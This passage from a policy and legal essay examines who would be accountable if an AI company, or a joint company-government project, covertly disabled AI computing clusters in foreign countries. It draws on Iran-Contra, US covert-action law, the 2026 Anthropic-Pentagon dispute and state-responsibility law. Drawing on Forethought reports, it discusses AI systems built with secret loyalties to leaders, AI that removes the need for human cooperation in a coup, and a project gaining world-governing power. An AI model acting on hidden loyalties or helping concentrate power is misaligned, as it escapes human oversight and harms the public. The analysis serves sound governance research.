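The House of Commons set up an inquiry in 1897 that condemned Rhodes and cleared Chamberlain, who was one of its members. The committee let Rhodes's solicitor withhold a batch of telegrams that he had shown to Chamberlain the year before. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, records an indignant member's objection that the House had recently forced an obstinate money-lender to appear before it over a much smaller matter. He also recalled an earlier complaint that the company's charter meant "limited liability for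 themselves and of unlimited liability for us". The Spectator (1900) reported that Chamberlain admitted three years later that the missing telegrams "did appear to imply the complicity of the Colonial Office", but maintained that they were worth no more as evidence than the ones the committee had read.

An AI operation would be harder to investigate in one respect. Much of the evidence about the raid came to light because it failed and the Boers captured a trunk containing code books and copies of telegrams. A successful cyber operation would leave B with broken machines but no prisoners. It would also need far fewer people, so fewer could refuse to take part, as some of Jameson's men did. Rhodes held public office and his company governed territory under a royal charter, which made it easier for foreigners to see the British state behind him. An AI company has no such office or charter,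 so B might take longer to blame A's government.

### Iran-Contra

Officials can also use a private body to get around their own legislature. In October 1984 the US Congress barred American intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. President Reagan wanted to keep them going. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the president's National Security Council staff, worked with retired general Richard Secord and businessman Albert Hakim. Their network, "the Enterprise", had aircraft, a ship, an airstrip and Swiss bank accounts. It flew weapons to the Contras and handled secret sales of American missiles to Iran, which officials hoped would free American hostages in Lebanon. Congressional investigators later found that the missile sales made about $16 million in profit, of which about $3.8 million went to the Contras.

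The arrangement collapsed in the autumn of 1986, when Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured one of its crew, and a Lebanese magazine reported the missile sales. North shredded documents, and John Poindexter, the national security adviser, tore up an order in which Reagan had retroactively approved the CIA's part in one shipment. Poindexter testified that he had deliberately not told Reagan about the money for the Contras, so that the president could deny knowing about it.

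An independent prosecutor charged fourteen people, and eleven pleaded guilty or were convicted by juries. But he had to drop the main charges against North because the government would not release classified documents for the trial. Appeals courts then threw out the convictions of North and Poindexter because witnesses might have drawn on testimony the two men had given Congress in exchange for immunity. President George H. W. Bush pardoned six others. By granting immunity, Congress learned a good deal about what had happened but made it harder for courts to punish anyone.

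Chamberlain's defenders can say that Rhodes's men went further than he had approved. Poindexter's case is more troubling because he deliberately kept his president uninformed. A senior official in version two could likewise keep A's head of government uninformed, and might think of it as loyalty.

The Enterprise also escaped Congress's control over funding by raising money from arms sales and foreign donors. According to North, the CIA's director, William Casey, wanted a permanent, self-financing organisation of this kind, ready to use "off the shelf". A frontier AI company would come closer to that than the Enterprise did, since it earns its own revenue and already has the capability. But North, himself an official, directed the Enterprise, and it could not have sold American missiles without officials to supply them. In version two the company has both the plan and the means, so an official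 who changed his mind would have to send in the police to stop it.

### The American government and the laboratories in 2026

In 2026 the US government often dealt with AI companies through informal requests and voluntary arrangements. The Commerce Department had agreements with frontier companies to test their models before release, and in May President Trump was due to sign an executive order extending the arrangement. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had phoned the president that morning. The draft order was mild and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The White House released a version on 2 June, which Tsiporah Fried's Hudson Institute report, *Who Governs the Machine?*,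 describes as requiring companies to give the government early access to new models. If that description is right, the order had changed a good deal since the draft.

The government could also be harsh. Fried describes how Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for every lawful military purpose. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. The government lifted the order within weeks, reportedly after the company agreed to strengthen safeguards and give the government access to future models before release. The government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI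 complied.

Kristina Daugirdas, in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, argues that private actors have a role in world affairs only as long as states let them, and that states can change their minds. The events of June support her argument, at least for a company in its home state. They also make a government's silence harder to excuse, because if A's government could shut down a company's best models worldwide overnight, it would struggle to persuade B that it had been unable to prevent an attack using them. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may also feel that it has to follow an official's suggestion.

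On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding". Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside evaluator and set up an independent board committee to receive the reports. There is no common auditor appointed by the government (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

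The accord would do little about version two even if every company kept to it. The companies promise to ensure that their models don't hack into systems in *unintended* ways, but in version two the company intends the hacking. An outside evaluator might come across the plan, but would report it to the company's board.

### Private firms and offensive cyber operations

The government has been more formal about letting companies attack foreign computers. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, it promised to "unleash the private sector" against adversary networks. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Is "Hackback" Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, read this as permission for companies to hack back at their attackers and called it "an incredibly dumb idea". Officials denied that they meant to permit this. One, quoted in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Yet Another Blog About Cyber Operations*, said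 the administration was "not interested in fighting pirates with pirates".

Five months later, on 12 August, Trump signed a memorandum that lets approved American companies break into foreign criminals' systems and destroy them on the government's behalf. Mondaq's *White House Launches Program For Private Sector Cyber Operations* sets out the terms. A director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must both approve each operation in writing beforehand. The target must be a criminal organisation that is not part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one. The companies receive no new legal protection. They must put up at least $1 million, a small sum for a frontier AI company, and they lose it if they break the rules.

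Reports differ on who, if anyone, can approve operations likely to kill people or count as an armed attack. Mondaq reports that the government is barred from approving them. Tom's Hardware's *White House authorizes private companies to launch 'hack-back' cyberattacks* reports that the two directors can't approve them but that a classified annex covers who can. The Contrarian's *Trump Just Gave Corporations a License to Hack* asks whether even the published safeguards will still be rigorous after the fiftieth operation.

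The clusters in B and D would not qualify as targets, because their owners are ordinary companies, not criminal gangs. The programme also works quite differently from tacit approval. One industry executive, quoted in Business Standard's *Trump enlists pvt sector to boost cyber-offensive arsenal against criminals*, compared its approvals to letters of marque, the licences under which private ships once attacked a government's enemies. A captain carried the letter so that his captors could not treat him as a pirate, but the company in version two has no such letter.

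The memorandum also requires American officials to presume that a criminal group is independent unless there is "clear intelligence" that a foreign government runs it. Tom's Hardware notes that this leaves Russian ransomware gangs open to attack even when the Russian state tolerates them. If B adopted the same rule, it could classify the company in version two as a criminal group that A merely tolerates, and license B's own firms to wreck the company's computers. Healey would have B hold A's government responsible instead, so either the company or the government would face consequences for the official's silence.

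### Is one official better than none?

The best argument for tacit approval is that it is quick and secret while still giving someone outside the company a chance to object. If B is days away from training an uncontrollable AI, a debate in A's legislature would take too long and would warn B. A five-minute conversation with a senior official could still prevent a disaster, because the official may know something the company doesn't, for example that B has already stopped the project or that D would read the operation as the start of a war.

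Speed is the weakest part of this argument. American law on covert action allows a president to approve an urgent operation orally, as long as someone records the decision at the time and turns the record into a written finding within 48 hours. If a company has time to brief an official, it also has time to ask for a recorded answer. Secrecy from B is a real advantage, but a small group can keep a formal order secret too, so tacit approval mainly adds secrecy from A's own courts and legislature.

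The official's chance to object has some value, but how much depends on whether he would object to a bad plan, and he has reasons not to. He could be blamed for blocking the plan if he refused and disaster followed, whereas if he stays silent he can later claim that he never agreed. His silence is therefore poor evidence that the plan is sound. As an invented example, suppose the company's leaders have an even chance of being right, and the official would stay silent 90% of the time if they were right and 80% of the time if they were wrong. His silence would raise the probability that they are right only from 50% to about 53%. If he instead had to sign his name, and would do so 80% of the time if they were right and 20% if they were wrong, his signature would raise the probability to 80%.

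The company can also choose whom to tell. Suppose each of five officials would independently object to a mistaken plan 70% of the time. The chance that at least one would let it pass is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. An official who objected might warn the others, which would lower that chance, but a company that knows the officials can start with the most agreeable one. This is the unilateralist's curse again, except that the outcome depends on the most permissive official instead of the most alarmed company.

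All five would probably also be judging the same evidence, which the company supplied. An official could have government experts test the evidence independently, but then more people would know, someone would probably write a report, and a superior would have to decide what to do with it.

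## Does a state-run or joint project make the decision accountable?

In version three of the test case, a joint project of the company and A's government disables the clusters in B and D on an order that A's head of government has signed. Unlike version two, this leaves a record of who authorized the action. The record only helps if someone outside the project can read it and act on it. Suppose again that A is the United States.

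### Before the president signs

The most relevant law is section 3093 of title 50 of the US Code, on covert action. It applies when the government tries to influence conditions abroad and intends to hide its role, as the United States and Israel reportedly did with the Stuxnet worm. The law forbids the president to authorize a covert action (GovInfo) unless he first determines, in a formal "finding," that it is "necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security (Congressional Research Service, 2019). The same rules cover cyber capabilities used in a covert action.

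A finding must be in writing, apart from the 48-hour allowance for emergencies, and it can't approve anything that has already happened. Congress wrote the ban on retroactive approval into law in 1991, after Iran-Contra, so a president could not authorize what the company did in version one by signing a finding the next morning.

The finding must also name each government agency with a significant part in the operation and disclose whether any third party will take part. But a government contractor doesn't count as a third party, so the finding need not mention the company if it works for the project under a contract, as it probably would.

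No finding can authorize a breach of the Constitution or an American statute, and no covert action may aim to influence American politics, public opinion or media. The second limit would rule out most versions of Critch's social sabotage, because a worldwide media campaign against dangerous AI would almost certainly reach Americans too. Neither limit would rule out the operation in the test case, because the federal hacking law exempts authorized intelligence work and the hacking laws of B and D aren't American statutes.

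Lawyers at the Justice Department, the intelligence agencies and the White House would read the draft, and any of them could object. But they all work for the president, who can choose whose advice to follow. In 2011, American aircraft were bombing Libya without approval from Congress, and the 60-day legal limit on unapproved "hostilities" was about to run out. The Pentagon's top lawyer and the acting head of the Justice Department office that advises presidents on the law told President Obama that the campaign counted as hostilities. Lawyers at the White House and the State Department thought it didn't, and Obama followed their advice.

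### What Congress finds out

A president has some choice about how to classify the operation, and this affects who in Congress hears of it and when.

| | Covert action | Military cyber operation | Hostilities under the War Powers Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The president, in a finding | The president, or the defense secretary if the president delegates the decision | The president |
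| Who in Congress hears | The two intelligence committees, or as few as eight members | The committees on the armed services and on defense spending | The whole Congress, through a report to its leaders |
| When they hear | Normally before it starts | Within 48 hours afterwards | Within 48 hours of the start, after consultation "in every possible instance" |
| How Congress can stop it | By persuading the president or cutting off money | By persuading the president or cutting off money | By not approving it within 60 days |

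Covert action seems to have the strictest rules, since the president normally has to tell Congress beforehand. If he decides that extraordinary circumstances require it, he can tell only the four party leaders in the House and Senate and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees. He can even delay telling those eight if he later explains why. None of them gets a vote, and a neighbouring section of the law, reproduced by CounselStack, does not require the committees' approval to start an operation.

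The eight would also struggle to judge a technical claim about an AI project in B. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members of Congress who knew of a secret surveillance programme, wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult his staff, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the programme continued.

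Notifying Congress can help stop an operation, but it depends on the president's good faith. In 1983 the Reagan administration reportedly dropped a plan to overthrow the military ruler of Suriname after the intelligence committees objected. The Congressional Research Service (2006) describes a 1986 agreement in which Casey, the CIA director, promised to notify the leaders of the Senate committee before an operation first supplied significant military equipment. Reagan had reportedly signed a finding for the Iran missile sales several months earlier. In it, he instructed Casey not to report the finding to Congress.

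A president who wants to avoid giving notice beforehand can also assign the operation to the military. In 2018 Congress classified secret military operations in cyberspace as "traditional military activities", which the covert action law exempts. The defense secretary must still tell the relevant committees about a sensitive operation, but that notice could come two days after the chips in B and D were disabled.

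The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed in 1973, would add little accountability. It limits hostilities without congressional authorization to 60 days, and an operation that ends in an afternoon would never reach that limit. It is also unclear whether a cyber operation counts as hostilities. The Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya did not count, partly because it put few American troops at risk, and a cyber operation puts none at risk.

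Congress would have more influence over later rounds, since the project would need money and staff to disable whatever B and D rebuilt. Congress could refuse to fund a second round, as it did with the Contras, but officials might secretly raise the money elsewhere, as Reagan administration officials did then.

### What the courts would do

In August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. President Clinton believed the factory was connected to Osama bin Laden and to chemical weapons, but many people later doubted the evidence, which included a soil sample. The factory's owner sued, and in 2010 the full federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case, ruling that judges cannot second-guess a president's decision to attack a foreign target.

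The owners in B and D would probably lose for the same reason. Members of Congress would probably lose too. When some of them sued over the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, the same appeals court held that they had no standing (the right to bring the case) because Congress had other means of stopping the president if enough members wanted to.

The signed order leaves the foreign owners worse off in one respect. In version one, they could sue the company for hacking them and hope that A's prosecutors would charge its leaders. In version three, a law makes the hacking legal, and American courts are unlikely to review the decision to do it.

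### How many people knew about the Manhattan Project

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging model of accountability. It cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making. The administration hid the money in vague lines of the army's budget. In 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and his colleagues told seven leading members of Congress about the bomb. Today a president can limit such briefings to eight members.

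Harry Truman was not among the seven. As a senator he led a committee on waste in war spending, and in 1943 he asked about a plant in Washington state. Stimson asked him to leave it alone, and he did. He became vice president in January 1945 still not knowing what the plant was for. He got his first full briefing on 25 April, nearly two weeks after Roosevelt died and he became president, which left him about three months to decide how to use the bomb.

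In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues inside the project tried to influence that decision by petitioning President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender on public terms. They sent the petition through official channels, and it didn't reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission, overseen by an unusually powerful joint committee with a right to know what the commission was doing. These controls were much better than the wartime ones, but they came after the government had used the weapon twice.

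A defender of the project would say that secrecy was part of winning a declared war against enemies who might have built the bomb first. The test case has no war, and D is an ally, but the leaders of an AI project would feel the same need for secrecy because they would believe they faced something at least as dangerous as Germany.

### The argument for state control

The accountability argument for a government-run project is that elected government is the best method anyone has tried for controlling political power. Forethought's note *AGI and World Government* starts from the possibility that AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI could soon disarm every army and stop anyone else from catching up. That project would govern the world, whether or not its leaders had intended it to. Nobody has tested corporate governance as a control on that kind of power. A private AGI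 would by default serve the chief executive, or a board and large shareholders whom the chief executive might outwit, collude with or ignore.

A government also has long experience of deciding when to use force, and it has rules, inspectors and military courts to govern those decisions, however often it breaks the rules. It can also monitor the company and, if necessary, seize control of it. Forethought expects that a government would take over the company anyway once it saw what the company was becoming, and that a rushed takeover would leave other countries out.

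The note presents these views tentatively, and part of its reasoning counts against them. It describes a private company as the least likely candidate to become a world government because the company's home government can step in. If the government runs the project, nobody at home has that kind of power over it. Other countries might have some, by threatening to go to war or to withhold parts for chip factories, but those threats are themselves dangerous.

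Elections are a weak control over a single secret act. Voters have to learn of it first, and then weigh it against taxes, schools and everything else. An American president in his second term can't run again. Congress can still impeach him, but removing him takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

### One project or several?

A government could lead one AI project and still let others compete with it. Plans for a Western equivalent of the Manhattan Project often go further and merge all the leading projects into one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that the effects of such a merger are very unclear, with a tentative guess that it would do more harm than good.

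Merging would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, since regulation could also curb some of it and competition gives companies reasons to publish safety research and expose each other's failures. Merging could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling all the West's chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to be careful. It might also lead China to pool its own, work harder at stealing the American models or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A single project would also leave fewer targets to secure, but the remaining one would be much more valuable.

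This affects whether anyone would want a drastic intervention. If merging lengthened a careful leader's advantage, the intervention would be less necessary. If it made China speed up, the project would have helped create the emergency that its leaders then cited to justify intervening.

Forethought's main worry about a single project is that it would concentrate power. With several projects, more people have the expertise to notice wrongdoing at one of them and a commercial reason to report it. A single project would also be closer to the government, because the president would not have to divide his limited attention among several AI companies.

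Suppose the president hears that someone in B is two weeks from training an uncontrollable AI. If several American companies are competing at the frontier, he can ask a rival of the company that produced the evidence to check it. Once those companies have merged into one project, nearly everyone who can judge the evidence works for the project that is asking to act.

Forethought acknowledges that a well-designed project could include checks to compensate for the lack of competition. But those checks would last only while the people in charge kept to them, whereas a company that mistreats its customers can lose them to a competitor. Forethought found no plan with a good enough answer to what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enough power.

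### When nobody has to carry out the order

Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes refused. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned, and his deputy also refused and lost his job. The third-ranking official at the Justice Department then fired Cox, but the refusals had shown the country that something was wrong, and the public reaction forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

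*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation. It warns that an organisation's AI systems might be loyal only to its leaders, that somebody might build secret loyalties into systems that seem to serve everyone, and that a few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. The report is about seizing power at home, but an AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials in a coup can also do the work of the planners, hackers and analysts otherwise needed for an attack abroad.

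A state operation would still involve more people than version one, because the law requires some paperwork and large organisations add to it. But their refusals would matter less. An analyst who thinks the evidence about B is poor can resign, but the project may not need an analyst. By contrast, the government had needed the work of the 69 colleagues who signed Szilard's petition.

Automation also makes it easier to combine this project with other powers. If the same AI drafts the legal justification, checks the intelligence and runs the operation, the president may receive several opinions that seem independent but all contain the same mistake.

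### Can the company and the government check each other?

A joint project might avoid some of this. The company understands the AI and the government has the legal power. A rule could require both to approve any drastic use of the AI, just as two officers must turn their keys to launch a nuclear missile.

A joint project is better at stopping mistaken plans if the partners judge each plan separately. Suppose each partner would approve a mistaken plan 30% of the time. If they decide independently, both would approve it 9% of the time. But if the government relies on the company's evidence and goes along with 90% of the mistaken plans the company approves, both would approve it 27% of the time, which is hardly better than the 30% if the company decided alone.

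Afterwards, each partner could blame the other. The government could say it had relied on the best technical advice available, and the company could say it had carried out a lawful order. Under a doctrine the U.S. Supreme Court set out in 1940, a contractor is generally not liable for damage it causes by doing what the government validly authorized.

Courts sometimes hold contractors liable. In November 2024 a Virginia jury ordered CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over their abuse at Abu Ghraib, the American military prison in Iraq. CACI had supplied interrogators but argued that the army controlled them. The verdict came sixteen years after the men sued, however, and they had a clear legal claim because no American law permits torture. The owners in B and D, by contrast, would be complaining about something the president had lawfully ordered, at least under American law.

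### What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon

The dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude is the best available evidence of how effective a company's refusal can be. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to remove all its limits. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin ruled on the government's response on 27 August 2026. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) contains an unusually detailed account of Anthropic's relationship with the department.

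Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. The company had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see directly how the department was using its model. It could refuse to sign an agreement, but it might never have known if the department broke one. A partner in that position can't ensure that a joint project acts only with its consent.

By January 2026 the usage policy for military customers already permitted offensive cyber operations. The operation in the test case kills nobody and involves no surveillance of Americans, so it wouldn't have crossed either of the limits that Anthropic risked its government business to keep. The company also didn't claim a right to judge individual operations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic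 Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

Anthropic faced penalties even for this limited refusal. At a meeting on 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called the company's concerns "understandable" but said he had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps compel it to provide Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Judge Lin noted that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, whereas applying the label meant treating it as a threat.

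The government has a democratic argument. According to Lawfare, it told the court that it feared hidden guardrails in Anthropic's products that would enforce the company's private morality and endanger soldiers and civilians. Voters didn't choose Amodei, and if his company could quietly prevent an operation that an elected president had lawfully ordered, it would have a power over the armed forces that no one had given it. Anyone who wants the company to act as a check in a joint project has to accept it having some of that power, and has to consider who would check the company.

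Judge Lin didn't think the government had acted on this fear. It had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models, and Anthropic had no hidden access to it once it was in use. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them, violating its rights to free speech and fair procedure, and she permanently blocked the label. MeriTalk reported that she left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means. She had written in March that the department "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). The ruling therefore protects a company that refuses, but the government can still ask another company, as long as others can do the work. If there were only one project, a refusal would be harder to work around, and the government would be much more tempted to use the Defense Production Act.

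Anthropic lost a parallel case about a second designation under a different law. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that designation while the case continued. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one. The majority held that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The two judges had no reason to doubt the company's intentions, but they thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized. The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented,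 writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, since it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, Anthropic's products remain off limits for defense work but not for the rest of the government.

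The courts took this dispute seriously, but Anthropic was an American company with a contract, good lawyers and a claim about its own treatment. Judge Lin's final judgment still took six months. Neither court had to decide whether any particular use of Claude was wise or lawful.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force. According to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, its job includes making "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (SI, short for super intelligence, is Trump's preferred name for AI). A plan to disable a dangerous project abroad could plausibly start with this task force.

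But the Force leaves the decision with the president. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* says that it reports to him and his chief of staff, and that its charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing legal powers. One of its leaders is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum justifying the label. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that being first will make it easier to deal with AI's risks, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The Force would give the president more organised advice, but from people he chose, and none of them could overrule him.

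### Safeguards for a centralized project

Most proposed safeguards are meant to stop the project's leaders from taking over their own country, so many would do little about an attack on someone else's computers. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. It also suggests limiting the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians, but the operation in the test case requires none of these activities.

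Forethought's proposal for wide transparency about the AI's capabilities and the project's risk analyses is more useful. The operation would stay secret, but outside experts would already have argued about how dangerous such systems are and how quickly a rival could build one. The eight members of Congress could then compare the president's claims with the experts' arguments.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends giving several parts of government access to powerful AI instead of leaving it all with the executive. If Congress had its own secure AI system, a senator in Rockefeller's position, unable to consult his staff, could at least ask it whether the evidence about B made sense. The system would need to use a different model from the project's, or it might repeat the project's mistakes.

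The same report recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power. Such a system would probably refuse the company in version one, which is committing a crime, but it would have no obvious reason to refuse a president with a valid finding. A developer could train it to refuse all attacks on foreign civilian computers, whoever gives the order. But after the September ruling, a defense secretary could label the developer a supply chain risk for doing so. If the ruling stands, the government can penalise a company for such a restriction even when the company is open about it.

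The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, proposes requiring advice and consent for major government deployments of AI. The phrase comes from the Constitution, under which the Senate must approve treaties and senior appointments. The requirement would give people outside the executive a veto, which none of the existing notice rules do. Its effect on the test case would depend on what counts as a deployment. If the Senate had to approve each new system, it could publicly forbid attacks on foreign clusters as a condition of approval, months before any emergency. But if it approved the system for "national security purposes", the president could treat that vote as permission for everything that followed. A vote on the operation itself would be a stronger check, but even if the Senate met in secret, a hundred senators would be more likely to leak the plan than eight members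 of Congress.

In its note on world government, Forethought favours a project run by a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement, with fixed voting shares and a date for renegotiating the terms. If D belonged to the coalition, it would have a vote on whether to disable its own clusters, though the others might outvote it. B would probably be outside the coalition. Forethought wants outsiders to receive large benefits and credible reassurance that the project will respect their sovereignty, because otherwise they might steal the models, cut corners on safety or attack. But a project can't easily give B that reassurance while keeping the ability to switch off B's computers.

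The Manhattan Project had one control of this kind. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. British officials formally consented in July 1945, but Congress never voted on the decision to use the bomb.

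## When does a company's act count in law as its government's act?

In the test case, B and D find that their clusters have stopped working, and their investigators may trace the attack to a company in A. The law allows B and D different responses depending on whether the attack was a crime by that company or an act of A itself.

Lawyers call this question *attribution*. The standard rules come from the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts regularly rely on them, and governments accept most of them as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it as law. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international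 obligations. Under Article 3, it can't excuse a breach by showing that its own law allowed the conduct. So even if the president's finding and the briefing of eight members of Congress complied with A's law, they would give A no defence against B.

### Officials and companies with public powers

Article 4 makes the conduct of any state organ, whatever its rank, an act of the state. After the Second World War, claims commissions treated the acts of mayors and police officers as acts of their states. In version three, A's head of government signs the order, so the order is A's act. This would be true even if A's constitution gave the head of government no power to sign it. Under Article 7, the conduct of officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions is still an act of the state, provided they act in an official capacity. In 1898, the Spanish government explained that this rule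 was needed because, in most cases, nobody could prove whether an agent had acted on orders.

A private company can also act for the state if the law gives it public powers. Article 5 covers companies such as a security firm that guards prisoners, or a railway with its own police. The state is responsible for the railway's policing but not for its ticket sales. The British South Africa Company, with its royal charter and armed police, looks like an Article 5 body. Its charter didn't authorize an invasion of the Transvaal, but Article 7 makes a state responsible even when such a body, like an official, exceeds its authority. Under today's rules, Kruger could have argued that Britain was responsible for the Jameson Raid whatever Chamberlain knew.

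A company that only sells AI models has no public powers. An American company approved under the August 2026 hacking programme might have some, because it attacks criminal networks on the government's behalf. Suppose it then used the same tools to disable clusters in B. If it counts as an Article 5 body and was acting in that capacity, the United States is responsible even though the company exceeded its authority. If it is only a contractor working under government instructions, the United States probably isn't, because a state is generally not responsible for the acts of a private agent who clearly goes beyond a lawful mission.

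Government ownership of a company does not by itself make the company's acts the government's in law. When Iran's state oil company seized an American firm's property, a tribunal declined to attribute the seizure to Iran without proof that the state had used its ownership to direct it. So the partial public ownership that Trump praised in June 2026 would not, on its own, make the US government responsible for what an AI company did.

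### How much control is enough?

Under Article 8, a private company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct that broke the law.

In the leading case, Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states. In 1986 the court held the United States responsible for its own support of the Contra rebels, and for the mining of Nicaragua's harbours by men whom the CIA had paid and directed. But it refused to hold the United States responsible for everything the Contras did. The United States had financed, trained and armed them and helped choose their targets, but they could still have committed murders and kidnappings without American control. Nicaragua had to show that the United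 States had "effective control" of the operations in which those crimes occurred.

By that standard, a government could supply a company with chips and classified data, buy most of its output, and still not be responsible for an attack the company chose to launch.

In 1999 another court, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, found this too strict. It was hearing the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb who had abused and killed Muslim civilians in 1992. Some of the charges applied only if the war was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting for Yugoslavia. The court held that "overall control" was enough for an organised armed group. Under this test, the state must do more than provide money and equipment. It must also help plan or supervise the group's military operations, but it need not order each one. For individuals and loosely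 organised groups, the court still required specific instructions from the state or its public approval afterwards.

The ICJ responded in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia. Bosnian Serb forces had murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995, which the court found was genocide. Serbia had funded and armed those forces, but the court saw no proof that it had ordered the massacre or had effective control of the operation. The court rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility, though it accepted that the test might suit the different question in Tadić's case. It still held that Serbia had broken a separate duty to prevent genocide, because leaders in Belgrade had influence over the killers and did not try to use it.

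Critics of the ICJ's test make the serious complaint that it rewards governments for keeping their distance from people they pay. A company in version two would benefit from the test. But a looser test would let B treat A as an attacker because of something a private firm decided by itself. The choice of test matters most for a joint project in which officials help to plan general operations, and the company then disables the clusters on its own initiative. A might be responsible for that under the overall control test, if a court treated the company like an organised armed group, but probably not under the effective control test.

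### Praise and adoption

A government can also take responsibility for an act after it has happened. On 4 November 1979, Iranian militants stormed the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The ICJ did not find that the militants were acting for the state at that point, although Iran had breached its duty to protect the embassy. On 17 November, Ayatollah Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay until the United States returned the former shah for trial. The court held in 1980 that Iran's leaders had made the occupation an act of the state by approving it and deciding to continue it as a means of pressure.

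Article 11 makes this a general rule, but only where the state clearly and unequivocally acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. Verbal approval isn't enough, so A's president could call the company's engineers heroes without making A responsible for what they did. If he told B that its clusters would start working again once it signed a treaty limiting AI, that would be much closer to Khomeini's adoption of the embassy seizure.

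### The official who says nothing

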